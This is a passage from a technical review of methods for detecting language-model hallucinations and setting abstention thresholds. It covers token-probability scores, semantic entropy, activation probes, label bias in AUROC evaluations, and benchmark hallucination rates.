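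When the researchers labelled answers by their similarity in meaning to a reference, Lowest Span Confidence beat perplexity by an average of 17.8 AUROC points and the minimum token probability by 4.7 across four question sets and four models. The results were much weaker on human labels. Lowest Span Confidence scored 0.587 on RAGTruth and 0.596 on FELM, a collection of longer answers with factual errors marked, while perplexity scored 0.473 and 0.573. Two scores that use the full probability distribution reached 0.63 and 0.65 on FELM.

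### Confidence in the first token

For a short factual answer, one token may be enough. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable tokens at the start of the answer, after skipping any spaces, punctuation or label such as "Answer:". They rescale the probabilities to add up to one, calculate the entropy $H$, and define first-token confidence as

$$\varphi=1-\frac{H}{\log 100}$$

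The value is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. A model evenly split between two names still gets 0.85, so the value is not the probability that the answer is right.

The researchers compared first-token confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers grouped by meaning, a measure closely related to semantic entropy. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about both popular and obscure subjects. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement. It was significantly better in only three of the six comparisons, so the two methods can be considered about equally accurate. But first-token confidence used roughly one eleventh as much computation to generate text, and it needed no second model to compare meanings. Combining the two raised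 AUROC by 0.021 on average.

This makes sense for questions whose answer is a name, because the first token largely determines the rest. It is less promising if the first token is just "The", or if a long answer makes several claims. Gabriel and Wang limit their conclusion to short factual answers and do not expect the score to catch confident errors.

### How labels can favour a score

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many studies use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra" and a model names Canberra in a full sentence, most of its words do not match, and the study may count the answer as wrong.

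Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish random labelling errors from errors that are related to the score under test. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $b$ of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the score, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

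$$0.5+(1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

If 10% of the answers in each group are mislabelled, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and a score of 0.70 falls to 0.66. All the scores move towards chance, but their order stays the same.

Mistakes in labeling answers right or wrong can change how uncertainty scores rank if those mistakes are correlated with a score. For example, if 50 of 100 answers are long and 50 are short, with 25 right and 25 wrong in each group, length does not predict correctness and its AUROC is 0.5. If a word-overlap measure marks all 25 of the long, right answers as wrong, the AUROC for length rises to 0.83. Any uncertainty score that simply increases with length would get the same result.

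Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice when they tested eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of labelling answers. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was a competitive score when the labels came from word overlap or similarity of sentence vectors, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people had checked, the language model judges agreed with people better than the other labelling methods did. The researchers recommend such judges but advise checking them against people first, because they can be biased too.

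Lowest Span Confidence is vulnerable to this problem. Qiao and colleagues labelled answers in the four question sets by word overlap and by sentence-vector similarity with reference answers, and any score based on the least confident part of an answer tends to rise with length. When the labels came from sentence vectors, perplexity's AUROC with Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B was 0.30 to 0.39 on SQuAD and CoQA, far below chance. A likely explanation is that correct answers in full sentences were marked wrong for not resembling a short reference, while their many predictable words kept perplexity low. If so, much of the 17.8-point gain comes from how the answers were labelled.

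*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the labels can affect the results. People checked 200 answers by Mistral 7B, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a judging model disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judging model. On Natural Questions, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judging model's. This is a fall of 31%, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell only from 0.709 to 0.700.

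In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. With four repetitions, the measured AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length can still be a sign of error. When Mistral's prompts included example answers before each question, the average length of its ten sampled answers predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, perplexity did better than length, with 0.784 compared with 0.721. A new detector should therefore outperform length on the same answers. HALT does, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HUB compared with 0.56 for length alone.

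### Perplexity across tasks and studies

AUROC figures from different papers are hard to compare. On RAGTruth, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.47 in Qiao and colleagues' test and 0.63 in Shapiro and colleagues'. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports 0.52 for mean log-probability, which ranks answers the same way as perplexity. These tests used different scoring models and different selections of answers.

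Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a classifier on the mean, minimum, variance and slope of an answer's log-probabilities, a method similar to HALT but simpler. It scored 0.87 on HaluEval, one of the collections in HUB, but 0.52 on RAGTruth. In their HaluEval test, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer, and a measure of text similarity that used no language model scored 0.98. HALT scores each answer separately, so it may not have this flaw, but success on HaluEval may still partly reflect how the false answers were written.

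*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison of 16 detectors, all run on the same output. Four Llama and Qwen models answered questions from 17 datasets, and GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The table averages AUROC over the four models. Length-normalised entropy here needs five sampled answers, and the correctness probe is SAPLMA.

| Task | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Correctness probe |
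|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.703 | 0.657 | 0.780 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.745 |
| Summaries | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.633 |
| Mathematics | 0.714 | 0.742 | 0.781 |
| Science problems | 0.590 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
| Code | 0.609 | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| Use of software tools | 0.769 | 0.710 | 0.892 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.705 | 0.662 | 0.687 |

Perplexity and sampled entropy performed about equally well overall, although perplexity needs only the original answer. Sampled entropy did better on mathematics, science and code, where answers involve several steps. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on most tasks. The probe beat perplexity on seven of the eight tasks, by as much as 15 points on science problems, but it was trained on labelled answers from the same datasets.

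Perplexity's usefulness also varied by model. On science problems it scored 0.645 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.513 with Llama 3.2 3B, so results from one model are a poor basis for choosing a detector for another.

The broad differences between tasks are more dependable than gaps of a few points. None of the more than 500 results in the main comparison is below 0.5, which is surprising with so many weak detectors. Li and colleagues may have reversed scores that ranked answers backwards. This would make the weakest methods look better than they are, because a user would not know in advance which scores to reverse. Five of the 32 results for length-normalised entropy also match those for perplexity to two decimal places, so some may be copying errors.

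### Which log-probabilities a service provides

The methods need different data from the company that runs the model. Lowest Span Confidence needs only the log-probability of each token in the answer. The Calibrated Entropy Score can work with a few alternative tokens, HALT uses 20 numbers per position, and first-token confidence uses 100 at a single position.

Shapiro and colleagues chose the top 20 tokens partly because most commercial services that return alternative tokens return at most 20. In 12 models they examined, the top 20 tokens held 95% to 99.7% of the probability. First-token confidence would probably also work with the top 20, but Gabriel and Wang tested it only with the top 100.

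Villani and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from OpenAI's service for GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o mini. They note that some other providers do not return log-probabilities. Users of those providers would need an open proxy model to score the text.

None of those four OpenAI models reasons in hidden text before answering. For a model that does, the log-probabilities of the visible answer alone could be misleading. Once the model has reached a figure in its hidden reasoning, it is likely to give that figure a high probability in the visible answer, whether or not the reasoning was right. Any sign of uncertainty may be in the hidden text, where the user cannot see it.

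## Using uncertainty to decide when a model should not answer

In selective prediction, a system uses an uncertainty score to withhold its most doubtful answers and reply "I don't know" instead. Its error rate then depends on the answers that look most certain, because the system keeps those. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested four small models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* and found that some answers with the lowest possible uncertainty were wrong. If enough of these answers are wrong, no uncertainty threshold can meet a strict limit on errors.

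### Setting the threshold

Let $r(x)$ be the uncertainty score for a question $x$. The system answers if $r(x)$ is at most a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 56 of them wrong has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 8%.

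Phillips and colleagues start from a target risk $\alpha$, such as 10%. They try different thresholds on a calibration set of questions whose answers are already labelled right or wrong. They keep the highest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. This method therefore needs some labelled answers even when the score itself needs no training.

The error rate on new questions may differ from the target. Target calibration error (TCE) is the average difference over a set of targets $\mathcal{A}$, which here run from 5% to 30%:

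$$\mathrm{TCE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\bigl|R_{\mathrm{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha\bigr|$$

$R_{\mathrm{test}}(\alpha)$ is the selective risk on test questions with the threshold tuned to $\alpha$. If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produce error rates of 10%, 10% and 16%, the TCE is 2 percentage points. An error rate below the target also raises the TCE, although few users would mind it. TCE also ignores coverage, so a system can score well while refusing nearly every question.

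### Four models and three sets of questions

The researchers took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. For each model and question set, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for setting the threshold and 150 for testing. A language model judged which answers were right.

One study compared a correctness probe with three scores based on entropy or probability. The first score was the mean negative log-probability of the answer, and the second was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. The third came from a small classifier that avoids the sampling by predicting from the model's activations whether semantic entropy will be high. The correctness probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, so a system could use it to refuse before the model writes anything.

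The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. The last column combines semantic entropy with the probe.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean log-probability | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

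Semantic entropy did better than the probe for Llama and Ministral but worse for Qwen. These figures have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen, but a large share of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero or close to it. This group contained both right and wrong answers, and semantic entropy can't rank the answers within it.

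### The risk floor

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and 600 of the answers get the lowest possible uncertainty score, with 60 of those wrong. The other 400 answers have various higher scores, and 300 of them are wrong, spread evenly over the range. No threshold can separate the 600 because their scores are identical, so the system must accept all of them or none. Accepting them gives an error rate of 10%, and raising the threshold increases that rate because three quarters of the additional answers are wrong. A system with a target error rate of 5% would have to refuse every question.

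This minimum is called a risk floor. It could be below 10% only if answers just above the lowest score were wrong less often than answers at the lowest score, which would be odd for a score that works.

The AUROC in this example is 0.84, about the same as Qwen's. In 70% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the right answer is at the minimum score and the wrong one is above it, so the score ranks them correctly. Both answers are at the minimum in only 14% of pairs, and each of these ties counts as half right. The score can't separate right answers from wrong ones within the group of 600, but this lowers the AUROC by only 0.07, even though a system with a strict target would answer only questions from that group.

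A small calibration set can make a target error rate appear achievable when it is below the lowest rate the system can reach. Among 150 questions with the same mix, about 90 answers would have the minimum score, and about nine of those would be wrong. There is about a 31% chance that seven or fewer of the 90 would be wrong. In that case, the system would accept the whole group as meeting an 8% error target, but its error rate on new questions would still be about 10%.

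Phillips and colleagues saw this kind of failure with Ministral 8B on BioASQ. The entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model answered hardly any questions. When they tuned the threshold to meet strict error-rate targets, the actual error rate stayed well above those targets.

Part of the error floor comes from using only ten samples, which will usually all repeat a wrong answer that has a probability of 0.97. With 100 samples, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so some of the tied answers would separate. But this takes ten times as much sampling, and all 100 samples would still usually repeat a wrong answer with a probability of 0.999. Mean log-probability rarely produces ties, but it also has a floor if the answers it scores highest are often wrong.

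### Does a correctness probe lower the floor?

A probe can rank answers that have the same entropy. Suppose it divides the 600 tied answers into 400 that look safe, of which 12 are wrong, and 200 that look risky, of which 48 are wrong. The system can then give only the 400 that look safe, with an error rate of 3%. Among Qwen's TriviaQA answers with zero semantic entropy, probe scores varied widely, and wrong answers often had riskier scores.

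Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression to combine each entropy-based score with the probe and concluded that this generally helps. Their detailed results support this for mean log-probability, where adding the probe raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set and lowered the average TCE on TriviaQA from 19 percentage points to 6.

The case for adding the probe to semantic entropy is much weaker. AUROC improved in only five of the 12 combinations, and TCE also improved in only five. With Qwen on TriviaQA, where the probe seemed most useful, AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.910, but TCE got worse, from 4.5 points to 7.7. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the combined score on the same 700 questions they had used to train the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the combined score probably gives it too much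 weight. The researchers acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

On MedicalQA, the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly, and for Gemma, six of the seven scores had the same TCE, 65.7 points. The paper substitutes the model's overall error rate when a score accepts no answers, so these six scores probably led the system to refuse every question at every target.

The probe also needs more labelled data. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and question set, each on 700 answers labelled right or wrong. Semantic entropy needs only the 150 labelled answers used to set the threshold, but it requires ten extra samples for every question.

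When its score is poor, a system can route the question differently instead of refusing to answer. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) routes questions according to confidence, using a probe on the model's intermediate layers that adds less than 0.1% to the computation. *Beyond Output Confidence* (2026) reports that combining output uncertainty with a second signal worked better than using uncertainty alone on three question sets.

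### Confident errors in financial answers

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether activations reveal confident errors that output probabilities miss. The main test used about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a dataset of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Each question requires a calculation, such as the percentage change in a figure between two years. Three open models worked through each question step by step, and a program compared the final number with the reference answer.

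Wang then sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

The probe used the model's activations averaged over the tokens of the answer. Wang compared it with four other signals: the mean log-probability of the whole response, the mean and minimum log-probability of the final answer, and the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. Wang also trained a classifier on all four signals, using the same labels as the probe. The table gives AUROC among confident answers only.

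| Model | Confident and wrong, share of all answers | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before answering | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe scored 0.11 to 0.16 higher than the combined output signals. Both methods learned from the same labels, so this gap is the best evidence that activations contain extra information. However, Wang also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, and it still reached 0.625 over all answers in a smaller test. That probe must have relied on surface features of the text, so a fair baseline is closer to 0.63 than to 0.5.

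The probe's advantage was largest when the model found the right figures but calculated wrongly, and when it got the sign wrong, for example by reporting a fall as a rise. The combined output signals had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.61 on these errors, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the probe. A model can write each step of a wrong calculation fluently, which may be why its token probabilities are so poor at detecting these errors.

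If staff could review 20% of Qwen's answers, choosing them by probe score would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for the combined output signals. The probe would catch 40% of confident errors and the output signals 25%, so both would still miss most of them. For Llama, the two methods caught the same share of all errors.

The probe also did not transfer well between FinQA and TAT-QA, a similar set of questions about annual reports. Training it on one and testing it on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and it then usually did worse than the output signals. A probe trained on TAT-QA did better than the output signals among confident answers on that dataset, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, and the difference was statistically clear for only one of the three models.

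### Honest refusals and invented citations

Between 4% and 11% of the confident errors Wang found were refusals repeated in all eight samples, such as a statement that the filing does not give the figure. The grading program counted these as wrong because the figure was available.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, point out that refusals can have low entropy even when they are the right response. A model trained to decline unanswerable questions may give "I don't know" a high probability, just as it does with a well-known fact. They conclude that entropy will become less useful for detecting dishonesty as models become more honest. Letting an honest refusal through does no harm, but low entropy no longer shows that the model can answer the question. Training may also remove mainly the guesses the model was unsure of, which would leave errors that are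 harder to detect.

Citations cause more trouble because invented references have lower entropy than real ones, according to Mason and Anand. Real references contain specific details that are harder for a model to predict than a plausible surname and year. A system that withheld high-entropy citations would therefore tend to remove real references and keep invented ones. Mason and Anand give no separate figures for citations or refusals, so the size of either effect is unknown.

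The overall results come from four models and 200 questions, half of them unanswerable and designed to provoke made-up answers. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% with the highest entropy raised this to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when choosing responses by length. Adding citation lookup raised it to 91.8%, but when the system could check only 10% of responses, adding the lookup lowered the result from 81.7% to 81.1%.

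Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to fake than wording, because ordinary training can't change entropy without also affecting correctness. Evidence that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident counts against their argument.

### How often leading models guess

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. It deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

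$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not get right, rather than by the number it answered.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate was 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score 0%.

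Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. These make up roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right, though rounding could move this figure by several points. The model answered about 91% of all the questions (its coverage), and about 13% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk).

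A model with 68% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would have the same net score but would answer only about one question in 100 wrongly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal.

The test records models' answers but not their token probabilities, so its hallucination rate doesn't show how many wrong answers were confident errors and how many a probability threshold could have stopped.
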